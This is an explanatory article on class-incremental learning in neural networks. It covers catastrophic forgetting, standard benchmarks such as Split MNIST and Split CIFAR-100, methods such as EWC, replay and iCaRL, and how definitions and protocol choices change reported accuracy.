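# Class-incremental learning: how the setting is specified and how protocol choices change reported forgetting

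## What is class-incremental learning, and why do networks forget?

In class-incremental learning, a model learns new classes in stages and must then distinguish between all the classes it has learned, without being given the stage a test example comes from. For example, an image classifier might learn cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, then have to choose among all four animals. This is a type of continual learning, in which one model is trained on data that arrives in stages and whose distribution changes over time. The training data available at one stage is called a task.

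When a trained neural network continues training on data from new classes alone, it rapidly and drastically forgets what it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting. To avoid it, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data, which takes a great deal of computation, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

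Training on a new task moves a network's weights away from the values that suited the old one, so some forgetting is expected. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, because many small weight changes could mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a little training on a second set of data drastically damaged what simple networks had learned from the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less. Several groups worked on remedies in the 1990s, including rehearsal of old data, and in 2013 two other groups showed that modern deep networks have the same weakness. The same network learns both sets of data well when they are mixed together during training, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

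### Ten digits in five pairs

The standard small example is Split MNIST. It divides MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits (60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), into five tasks of two digits each. If the digits are taken in order, a network learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and it sees the images of each pair only during that pair's task. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) paired the digits at random in each run and trained a network with two hidden layers for 2,000 steps on each pair, with 128 images per step.

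Most of what goes wrong is visible in the network's last layer, called the output layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The output layer has one unit for each digit, and each unit uses its own weights to compute a score as a weighted sum of the features. A function called softmax then converts the ten scores into probabilities that sum to one, so raising one digit's score lowers the probability of all the others. A network with one output layer for all classes is single-headed. A multi-headed network has a separate output layer for each task, and someone has to specify which one to use.

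Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct digit gets a low probability. Mai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, write out its gradient for the output weights. Turned into a single training step on an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, it changes the weights $W_i$ of class $i$ by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}_{i=y} - p_i)\,\phi(x)$$

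where $\phi(x)$ are the features, $p_i$ is the probability the network currently gives to class $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathbb{1}_{i=y}$ equals one for the correct class and zero for the rest. The bracket is positive for the correct class and negative for every other class. In most such networks the features cannot fall below zero, so each image raises the output of its own class and pushes down all the others.

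This does no harm during the first task. Training on an image of a 0 raises the "0" output and lowers the "1" output, training on an image of a 1 does the reverse, and the opposing updates reach a balance that separates the two digits. The outputs for 2 to 9 only go down, because no image has those labels.

Then the first 2 arrives. The network has so far been trained only on zeros and ones, so suppose it gives "0" a probability of 0.70, "1" a probability of 0.29 and "2" a probability of 0.01. The training step raises the weights of "2" in proportion to 0.99 and lowers those of "0" and "1" in proportion to 0.70 and 0.29. Zeros and twos share features, such as a curved stroke at the top, so the score for "0" also drops on images of zeros. In the first task, the next zero would have raised that score again, but the second task contains no zeros. The downward push weakens as the probability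 of "0" shrinks, but it never reverses, and by the end of the task the network classifies almost every image as "2" or "3".

Experiments support this. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, trained a network on 100 classes of object, ten at a time, with no protection against forgetting. When they tabulated its answers at the end, every one was a label from the last ten classes. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the output weights after training on ten classes in five pairs. The weights and constant offsets (biases) for the last pair were clearly out of proportion to the rest. In some of their tests, where they froze the earlier layers, changing the design of the output layer improved accuracy considerably without any other defence against forgetting.

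The earlier layers normally change too. The weights for "0" fitted the features at the end of the first task, so they no longer match once training on 2 and 3 alters those features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A feature can fade, or it can turn towards another feature until the two can't be distinguished, and in both cases later layers cannot recover the lost information. A feature can also stay distinct but change direction, so that later layers no longer interpret it correctly. Refitting those layers then restores the lost performance. In the paper's simplified model, ordinary gradient descent does not change a feature that the new task never activates, and it most damages features that both tasks use but with opposite implications for the answer.

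A network that perfectly remembers how to separate 0 from 1, and has learned to separate 2 from 3, may still be unable to separate 1 from 2, because it was never trained on the two together. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this is why methods that only preserve old knowledge do badly in class-incremental learning. Their hypothesis fits the results well. If it is right, some errors commonly attributed to forgetting involve distinctions the network never learned.

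### The two baselines

Papers usually report a method's score between two reference points. The lower one is the fine-tuning baseline, in which the network trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, as in the example above. The upper one is joint training, in which the network trains on the data of all tasks at once. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use "fine-tuning" differently, for a gentler procedure that leaves the old task's output layer unchanged and takes small steps to limit changes in the layers below.

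The commonest score is final average accuracy. If $a_{T,j}$ is the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the network has learned all $T$ tasks, then

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

This describes where the network ends up. Forgetting is a separate quantity, which compares a task's accuracy with its own earlier best.

On class-incremental Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues measured a final average accuracy of 98.17% for joint training and 19.89% for fine-tuning, averaged over 20 runs. The fine-tuning score reflects no memory of the earlier digits, even though it is about twice the 10% expected from guessing. A network that classifies nearly every image of the last two digits correctly and every other image incorrectly scores just under 20%.

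### Four methods

Four methods come up again and again in this literature.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, liken it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, and they make the spring stiffer where the old task depends more on that weight. For a new task B after an old task A, the loss becomes

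$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{A})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $w_i^{A}$ is its value at the end of task A, $F_i$ estimates its importance to task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps no old images. Before training on a new task, Li and Hoiem run the new images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. They then train the network to reproduce those probabilities while it learns the new labels, a technique known as distillation. Their network had separate outputs for each task, so any class-incremental version of LwF is an adaptation of the original method.

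Experience replay (ER) stores some old examples and mixes them into later training, so that images of 0 and 1 keep raising the outputs for their own classes. It protects some old classes better than others. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports that the old classes most subject to interference from new ones also tend to be those whose stored examples represent the full original data least well.

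iCaRL also stores examples, known as exemplars, and also uses distillation, but it ignores the output layer when it classifies. It averages the features of each class's exemplars and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. Because Rebuffi and colleagues recompute these averages whenever the features change, they do not go out of date in the way output weights do.

### Split CIFAR-100, and the trouble with names

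MNIST is easy by modern standards, so most studies add a harder benchmark, usually Split CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 500 training and 100 test images for each. van de Ven and colleagues divided it into ten tasks of ten classes and measured 49.78% accuracy for joint training and 7.71% for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is again what a network would score if it classified about 77% of the last task's test images correctly and all the others incorrectly.

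Four papers use the name Split CIFAR-100 for different experiments. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) uses ten tasks of ten classes, *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) uses five tasks of twenty, and Mai and colleagues used twenty tasks and showed the network each new image only once, as it arrived. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) also uses ten tasks of ten but gives each task its own output layer, which makes the experiment task-incremental because the network is told which ten classes to choose from. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) found versions with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. They add that researchers commonly draw a new grouping and order of classes for each run, so two studies with the same number of tasks may still have trained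 on different sequences.

The same method name can also refer to different implementations. Mai and colleagues had to replace iCaRL's way of choosing exemplars because the original needs all the images of a class at once, which their setting did not allow. Van de Ven and colleagues gave the distillation term in LwF less weight than an earlier implementation had, and LwF's accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 improved substantially.

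Reported results for EWC vary widely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported that it preserved old tasks well, and Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that it reduces forgetting significantly in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Yet van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, cited other papers in which it failed dramatically, and in their own tests it failed completely on class-incremental Split MNIST. These results can all be correct, because the experiments differed in what they required of the network. The favourable digit experiments used permuted MNIST, where every task contains all ten digits with the pixels shuffled differently, or rotated MNIST. Neither requires the network to distinguish between classes learned in different tasks.

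The discrepancy can be large even when the dataset, method and division into tasks all match. With ten classes at a time on CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues reported 64.1% for iCaRL, while van de Ven and colleagues reported 37.83%, even though the second study kept more exemplars (100 per class, against 20 per class by the end of training in the first). The 64.1% is an average over all the stages of training, including the early ones with few classes to choose from, whereas the 37.83% is the average accuracy after the final stage. The networks also differed. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 32-layer network that reached 68.6% under joint training. That is almost 19 points above the joint-training score in the other study, which used image-processing layers that were pretrained on a related dataset and kept fixed.

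## What exactly does the class-incremental setting require?

Published definitions of class-incremental learning all require the model to choose among all its classes at test time without being given the task identity, meaning which task an example belongs to. They differ on most other requirements. Some don't allow a class to return in a later task, some don't allow the learner to keep old images, and many don't specify what information the learner has during training. Two papers can therefore use the term correctly while studying different problems.

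### The requirements in the iCaRL paper

Rebuffi and colleagues set three conditions for calling an algorithm class-incremental:

1. It can learn from a stream in which examples of different classes occur at different times.
2. At any time, it provides a competitive classifier for all the classes observed so far.
3. Its computing and memory needs stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as the number of classes increases.

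"iCaRL: Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning" (2017) sets three requirements for a class-incremental method. The method must learn from a stream of data in which different classes appear at different times. At any point, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its computation and memory must stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as the number of classes increases. The paper regards the first two requirements as the essence of the setting. The third rules out the trivial solution of storing every training image and retraining an ordinary classifier whenever a new class arrives. It also rules out the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with all the stored training images.

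Nothing in this list refers to tasks. A class may return later, and the learner may keep old images as long as it limits the total. iCaRL keeps a fixed total and divides it equally among the classes, so every new class leaves fewer images for each of the others.

Rebuffi and colleagues don't say how accurate a "competitive" classifier must be or how slowly the memory must grow. Van de Ven and colleagues tested iCaRL with 100 stored images per class, so its memory grew in proportion to the number of classes and reached 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, by the end of Split CIFAR-100. A strict reader could say this breaks the third condition.

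The "at any time" requirement has also become weaker in practice. Two surveys, *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), define the evaluation as a test after each task, so a model that performs badly halfway through a task can still score well.

### Single-headed and multi-headed evaluation

In 2018 two groups described the test conditions more precisely, and both used the network's output layers, or heads, to name them. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, wrote the difference in terms of the classes the model has to choose from. If $Y_j$ is the set of classes in task $j$, and the model has trained on $k$ tasks, then for an image from task $k$ it needs

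$$\text{single-headed: } f:\mathcal{X}\to Y_1\cup\dots\cup Y_k \qquad\qquad \text{multi-headed: } f:\mathcal{X}\to Y_k$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible images. Multi-headed evaluation supplies the task identity and single-headed evaluation does not. After training on all five pairs of digits, a multi-headed network looking at a 9 only has to choose between 8 and 9, while a single-headed network has to choose among all ten digits. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that if a task contained only one class, its task identity would be the answer.

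In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) listed five conditions that experiments should meet, with researchers disclosing any that are unmet. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough for the model to confuse them, all tasks should share an output layer, the model should not be told at test time which task an input comes from, it should not be retrained freely on old data, and there should be more than two tasks.

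Farquhar and Gal also noticed that "multi-headed" covers two procedures. Some experiments restrict the network's answers to one pair of digits, but only at test time. Others also restrict training, so that each pair of digits trains only its own outputs. Their single-headed version has neither restriction.

Suppose a network trains only the outputs for the current pair of digits but has to choose among all ten at test time. Chaudhry and colleagues would call this single-headed because their definition concerns the test, but Farquhar and Gal would not. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) is stricter still, and uses the term only for experiments in which neither the network nor the training algorithm knows the current task and the loss always covers every class.

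### What differs between an old task and a new one

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, instead compared how the input distribution $P(X)$, the label distribution $P(Y)$ and the label space (the set of labels the model can give) change from one task to the next.

| Hsu and colleagues' name | Does $P(X)$ change? | Does $P(Y)$ change? | Separate label spaces? |
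|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental domain learning | Yes | No | No |
| Incremental class learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incremental task learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Split MNIST can be set up as a domain-, class- or task-incremental problem. In the domain version, the network has two outputs. Zeros train the first output and ones the second during the first task, then twos and threes train the same two outputs during the second. The images change, but about half the labels in each task are for the first output, so $P(Y)$ stays the same. In the class version, the network has ten outputs. The labels are half 0 and half 1 in the first task, then half 2 and half 3 in the second, so $P(Y)$ changes as well. In the task version, each pair of digits has its own output layer, and the task identity determines which layer is used.

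The scheme is precise, but it depends partly on an incidental property of the dataset. $P(Y)$ stays constant in the domain version because MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit. If threes were rare, $P(Y)$ would shift in the domain version too, although the model would still be choosing between the same labels.

The term "label space" can also mislead, because papers use it in different senses. Hsu and colleagues mean all the labels the network can give, so they put all ten digits of the class version in one label space, of which each task uses an exclusive part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, mean the classes that occur in one task. They therefore write that class-incremental tasks have disjoint label spaces, which doesn't contradict Hsu and colleagues.

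### Three scenarios as three mappings

Van de Ven and Tolias independently developed a similar three-way division, based on what the model must do at test time. These three types of problem are now usually called scenarios. In a 2022 paper, van de Ven and colleagues define each by the function the model has to learn.

Every image $x$ has a task label $c$ and a label $y$ that gives its class within the task. If the digits are paired in order, an image of a 5 belongs to the third task and is the second digit of its pair. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of task labels and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of within-task labels. On Split MNIST the three scenarios are then:

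| Scenario | Function to learn | Question at test time for an image of a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$ | This image is from the pair 4 and 5. Which of the two is it? |
| Domain-incremental | $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? (With the digits in order: is it even or odd?) |
| Class-incremental | $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$ | Which of the ten digits is this? |

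In the task-incremental scenario, $c$ is an input, so it makes no difference whether the model answers "second" or "5". Anyone who knows the pair can convert one answer into the other. In the domain-incremental scenario, the model neither receives $c$ nor has to infer it. In the class-incremental scenario, it has to infer both $c$ and $y$. Most networks do this in one step, mapping the image directly to one of the ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues write this mapping as $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{G}$, where $\mathcal{G}$ contains every combination of task and within-task label.

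The domain-incremental question looks odd for digits, especially when the pairs are random, because the "first" digits then have nothing in common. The supplement to the same paper gives a more natural example, in which a model learns cats and chickens in one task, then dogs and ducks in another. The task-incremental question is "cat or chicken?" for images from the first task and "dog or duck?" for images from the second. The domain-incremental question is "mammal or bird?", which puts cats and dogs in the same class. The class-incremental question asks which of the four animals an image shows, so cats and dogs are separate classes.

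Training a separate network for each task and adding a component that picks the right one does not make a domain- or class-incremental problem easier, because that component has to learn $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}$, which is itself a class-incremental problem.

### One dataset, three scenarios

The same training data can serve all three scenarios, so the name of a dataset does not identify the scenario. Permuted MNIST, for example, includes all ten digits in every task but shuffles their pixels differently each time. In the task-incremental scenario, the model is given the shuffle and must identify the digit. In the domain-incremental scenario, it must identify the digit without being given the shuffle. In the class-incremental scenario, it must identify both, so ten shuffles produce 100 classes. Most researchers treat Permuted MNIST as domain-incremental, but van de Ven and colleagues cite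 published examples of the other two.

The number of output heads also does not identify the setting, because a single-headed network can be used in all three versions. It needs ten outputs in the domain-incremental version and 100 in the class-incremental version. In the task-incremental version, it can use the task identity in its earlier layers.

Van de Ven and colleagues tested this with context-dependent gating, switching off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each shuffle. The network had one output layer but needed the task identity to select which units to switch off. With no other protection against forgetting, it reached a final average accuracy of 90.55%, compared with 79.29% for a network that used the task identity to choose between separate output layers. Classifying these experiments by the number of output layers would put the first in the wrong scenario.

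For this reason, van de Ven and Tolias prefer to define scenarios by test conditions and to treat output heads as one possible design. Their division also separates the domain-incremental and class-incremental scenarios, both of which the term "single-headed" covers.

### Streams without clear boundaries

Van de Ven and Tolias assumed in 2019 that training has clear boundaries between tasks. They wrote that the three scenarios "no longer apply" if the data changes gradually. The 2022 paper drops this assumption.

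It does so by separating two things that earlier descriptions had treated as one. The context set is the collection of distributions from which the training data comes, such as one distribution for each pair of digits. The data stream is the order in which samples from those distributions reach the learner. It consists of a series of experiences, and the learner has free access to the data of the current experience but not to that of earlier or later ones. Van de Ven and colleagues write observation $i$ of experience $t$ as

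$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} p_c^{t,i}\,\mathcal{D}_c$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the distribution of context $c$ and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that this observation comes from it. The context set describes what can change over time, and the probabilities describe how it changes.

In Split MNIST, each experience contains all the training data of one context, so one context has probability one and the rest have probability zero. Most papers call both the context and the experience a task. The formula also covers streams that mix contexts. In one of the paper's examples, the learner receives 10,000 small batches that shift gradually from one pair of digits to the next. At batch 1,000, each image is equally likely to come from the first pair or the second, and the first pair returns near the end. The problem is still class-incremental because the model has to name the digit.

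This framework can also describe mixed problems. Suppose the digits arrive in pairs and at different angles. If the model has to identify any of the ten digits, but not the angle, the problem is class-incremental in the digits and domain-incremental in the rotation.

The change of definition matters when reading the literature because the 2022 definition allows class-incremental experiments with gradual transitions, which the 2019 definition rules out. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that their preprints helped to spread the narrower usage. Wang and colleagues keep to that usage and list task-free learning and learning with blurred boundaries as separate scenarios.

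### What the learner knows during training

Even with clear boundaries, the scenario specifies only part of an experiment. Masana and colleagues compare methods that need no task identity at test time, make several passes over the data, keep a network of fixed size, train from scratch and can handle complex images. They state that only the first property separates class-incremental from task-incremental learning. The others are criteria for choosing which methods to compare.

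The 2022 mappings cover only testing, so they leave open whether the learner has the task identity during training. Van de Ven and colleagues note that class-incremental experiments often supply task labels implicitly during training. In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) explain that if a batch contains only images labelled 3 and 4, and those digits occur together in one task and nowhere else, the labels reveal the task.

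Wang and colleagues' definition also requires that the learner be given task identity during training. When task identity is not given, they call the problem task-free continual learning. *Continual Learning* (2020) likewise assumes that the learner has task labels during training but not at test time.

Inferring the task from the labels is not quite the same as being told it, because the inference fails if a class occurs in two tasks and reveals a boundary only after the new data has started to arrive. That may be too late for EWC, which has to estimate the importance of each weight before training on the new task. If the old images are no longer available by then, it can't make the estimate.

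### Which outputs take part

Another open choice is which output units are active, meaning which classes can receive a probability above zero. If $A$ is the set of active units and $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, the network computes

$$p_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in A} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } i \in A\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When a network trains on 2 and 3 after 0 and 1, there are three common choices for $A$:

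- **All ten digits.** Van de Ven and colleagues used this option in 2022. It requires the designer to know the total number of classes in advance.
- **The digits seen so far, 0 to 3.** This is called an expanding head, and van de Ven and Tolias used it in 2019. iCaRL also adds outputs as new classes arrive, although it does not use softmax.
- **Only the current digits, 2 and 3.** Zeno and colleagues call this the "labels trick", because the learner can read the active classes from the labels in each batch.

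Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference between the first two options in their experiments. The third can make a large difference because it stops training on new classes from lowering the outputs of old ones. If "0" is inactive, its probability is zero, so training on an image of a 2 doesn't change the output weights of "0".

Zeno and colleagues report that training only the outputs for the current task's classes raises average accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST from about 20% to about 50% for all the algorithms they tested. This gives the learner no new information, since the labels were always available, and the learner must still choose among all ten digits at test time. When Masana and colleagues made the same change on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, the final average accuracy of their fine-tuning baseline rose only from 7.9% to 10.1%. Both versions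 are plausible implementations of "fine-tuning", so a paper that reports this baseline should specify which outputs were trained.

Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) point out in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* that the labels trick never trains the network to distinguish between classes from different tasks. The trick also fails if a batch contains only one class, because the single active output then has a probability of one whatever its score, and the network learns nothing from the batch. Masana and colleagues find it natural to activate all the classes seen so far when the learner replays old images, because every class then has examples that can raise its output.

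### How many times the learner sees the data

The scenario does not specify how many passes the learner makes over the training data either. Masana and colleagues allow many passes over the current task's data and exclude the online setting, in which the learner sees each example only once. Zhou and colleagues treat the online setting as a special case of class-incremental learning, while Wang and colleagues list it as a separate scenario. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias argue that a single pass tests how efficiently an algorithm uses its examples. They consider this unrelated to whether the stream has clear tasks, although papers on "streaming" learning often combine the two.

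Studies that allow repeated passes can also differ widely in how many they make. On Split MNIST, Hsu and colleagues made four passes over each pair of digits, while van de Ven and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps per pair, or about 21 passes. On Split CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps of 256 images on tasks of 5,000 images each, or 256 passes.

### Returning classes and stored images

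Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a class may appear in more than one task and whether the learner may keep old images. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) calls disjoint classes a "core constraint" of class-incremental learning and says that earlier tasks' datasets are no longer accessible. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also requires that tasks share no classes and allows no access to other tasks' data during training.

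Other papers include a memory in the definition. In *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos (2020) give the learner all the data for the new classes and a bounded set of exemplars from the old ones. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) also includes a small memory buffer. It concedes that strictly separated batches of classes "may appear a bit specific", since data in many applications is more mixed, but defends them as a way to compare techniques.

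| Source | Can a class return in a later task? | Can the learner use old training images? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Not ruled out | Yes, if memory stays bounded or grows very slowly |
| Belouadah and colleagues | No, each stage brings new classes | Yes, a bounded set |
| Masana and colleagues | No | Optionally, a small set |
| *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* | No, but the paper presents this as a simplification | Yes, a small set |
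| van de Ven and colleagues | Yes, in the general version | Past data is not freely available, but a method may keep a memory |
| Zhou and colleagues | No in the standard setting, yes in a "blurry" variant | No in the main definition, which they then relax |
| Wang and colleagues | No, this would be a different scenario | Little or none |
| Lai and colleagues | No | No |
| *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* | No | No |

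The ban on returning classes is best understood as a convention. It makes experiments easy to build and compare, and it ensures that the learner never trains on an old class again. Farquhar and Gal described it in 2018 as current practice, and listed overlapping tasks among the harder problems researchers should move on to.

A ban on old data is harder to defend as part of the definition. A ban on storing any old images would exclude iCaRL, which used the name "class-incremental learning" for a setting that permits a bounded memory. Some authors who write that old data is inaccessible probably mean only that the full datasets are unavailable. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, first assume access only to the current task's data, then relax this to allow a stored set of exemplars.

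The definition is clearer if storage is treated as a separate choice. *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) defines the setting first and then divides it into a version with exemplars and an exemplar-free version, in which the learner trains only on the current task. *Quantum-Gated Task-interaction Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also uses a separate name, the "exemplar-free setting", when stored data is banned, and presents disjoint classes as an assumption. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias forbid stored data in their own experiments, but describe this as one of several assumptions that vary between class-incremental studies. Another, which they note has received less attention, is that the learner starts with a suitable pretrained network. This assumption is especially common in studies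 that ban stored data.

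## How much changes when the model is told the task at test time?

Telling a model the task at test time can change its accuracy by nearly 80 percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on the method, the dataset, and whether the model must otherwise infer the task. Van de Ven and colleagues measured this in 2022 by running the same methods on the same data in all three scenarios.

### The 2022 comparison

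The study used Split MNIST, with five tasks, and Split CIFAR-100, with ten. Each score is a final average accuracy over 20 runs on Split MNIST and ten on Split CIFAR-100. The networks and training schedules were as similar as the methods allowed, and the learner had the task identity during training in every scenario. The convolutional layers used for Split CIFAR-100 were pretrained and stayed frozen, so each method only had to protect the layers above them. ER could store 100 images per class.

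| Method | MNIST, task-incremental | MNIST, domain-incremental | MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| ER | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
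| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

These scores come from small networks, and later methods do far better, but the differences between the columns are still useful. EWC and ER are practically tied in the task-incremental scenario on both datasets. In the class-incremental scenario, ER leads by 68 points on Split MNIST and 29 points on Split CIFAR-100, because EWC falls to about the level of fine-tuning.

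The domain-incremental results on Split MNIST are also worse than they look. A network that classified the last pair of digits perfectly and guessed on the other four pairs would score 60%, which is almost exactly the fine-tuning score. EWC scores 2.9 points more than fine-tuning, but both scores have standard errors of about 1.6 points, so even that advantage is uncertain.

Raw scores from different scenarios aren't directly comparable, because the model chooses from a different number of outputs. On Split CIFAR-100, it has ten in the domain-incremental version and 100 in the class-incremental version. Joint training, which sets the ceiling, scores slightly lower with ten outputs than with 100, probably because each of the ten covers ten unrelated classes, one from each task.

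Each score therefore needs to be compared with the joint-training score from the same scenario. ER's scores of 39.00% and 37.57% are close, but they fall 7.9 and 12.2 points short of joint training. On Split CIFAR-100, ER closes 86% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training in the task-incremental scenario, 72% in the domain-incremental and 71% in the class-incremental, while EWC closes 86%, 11% and 1%.

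The effect of withholding the task identity also depends on the dataset. In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias tested EWC on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST. It scored 94.74% when told which pixel shuffle applied, 94.31% when not told, and 25.04% when it had to identify the shuffle as well as the digit. On Split MNIST, in the same paper, EWC lost about 35 points when it was not told the task, even though it did not have to identify it.

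These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the information given at test time, because the scenarios also differed in training. In the task-incremental runs, each task trained only its own outputs. In the class-incremental runs, training on new classes also lowered the outputs of old ones. The "labels trick" prevents this without giving the model any extra information at test time. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) reports 33.01% with the trick on class-incremental Split MNIST, against 19.92% for fine-tuning, a smaller gain than Zeno and colleagues had reported. Part of the difference between the columns therefore comes from how the outputs were trained.

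### Classes that never meet in training

Even without that push, the network still has the harder problem of distinguishing classes it never sees together. A classifier for ten digits has to distinguish 45 pairs of digits, but Split MNIST places only five of those pairs in the same task and splits the other 40 across tasks. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs of classes are split across tasks.

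Khademi Nori and Kim build a theory on these pairs. They rewrite the loss of an ordinary classifier as a sum over pairs of classes, which separates into two parts:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_{i}|P_{ii}(\theta)|+\sum_{i\neq j}|P_{ij}(\theta)|$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $|P_{ii}|$ is the loss on pairs within task $i$, and $|P_{ij}|$ is the loss on pairs with one class in task $i$ and the other in task $j$. Training on one task at a time minimises the terms of the first sum in turn but never minimises the second sum. Khademi Nori and Kim call the resulting errors task confusion. They reserve "catastrophic forgetting" for a rise in an old task's within-task loss $|P_{ii}|$.

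Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each input is a point with two coordinates, and the score of a class is the sum of the coordinates multiplied by that class's two weights. The first task contains one point of class 0 and one of class 1, and the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them. The second task contains one point each of classes 2 and 3, which the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate. The weights of the first two classes stay exactly as they were, as if a perfect regulariser had protected them. The four points then get these scores:

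| Point | Correct class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The classifier gets all four points right when it is told the task and compares only class 0 with 1 or class 2 with 3, but it gets all four wrong when it has to choose among all four classes. Lesort and colleagues point out the error on the first point, and the same calculation shows the other three. Training could not have corrected the first error, because the weights for class 3 didn't exist during the first task and the point (−1, 1) was no longer available during the second.

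They extend the example into a proof that protecting old weights can't ensure correct class-incremental classification. It may still work in some cases, for instance when the classes lie far apart, because the network can separate classes it was never trained to tell apart. They also trained a network on three datasets in sequence: digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. EWC and two similar methods clearly beat fine-tuning when the network was told which dataset each image came from, but did little better than fine-tuning when it had to choose among all 30 classes. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both versions. The test was somewhat unfavourable to EWC, because they tuned its penalty for the easier version and reused it in the harder one.

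Missing comparisons between classes from different tasks affect the features as well as the output weights. In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, both replaying the same kind of stored images. One network learned its features by comparing each image with all the classes seen so far, and the other by comparing it only with classes from the same task. The researchers then froze both networks' features and retrained the output layers on a balanced set of stored images from every class.

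With five stored images per class, the two networks were level within the margin of error. With 20 images per class, the first network reached 40.55% and the second 34.8%. With the largest memory tested, the scores were 66.8% and 56.6%, and the gap grew to 15 points with twenty tasks instead of ten. The benefit of comparing classes across tasks therefore increased with the number of stored images.

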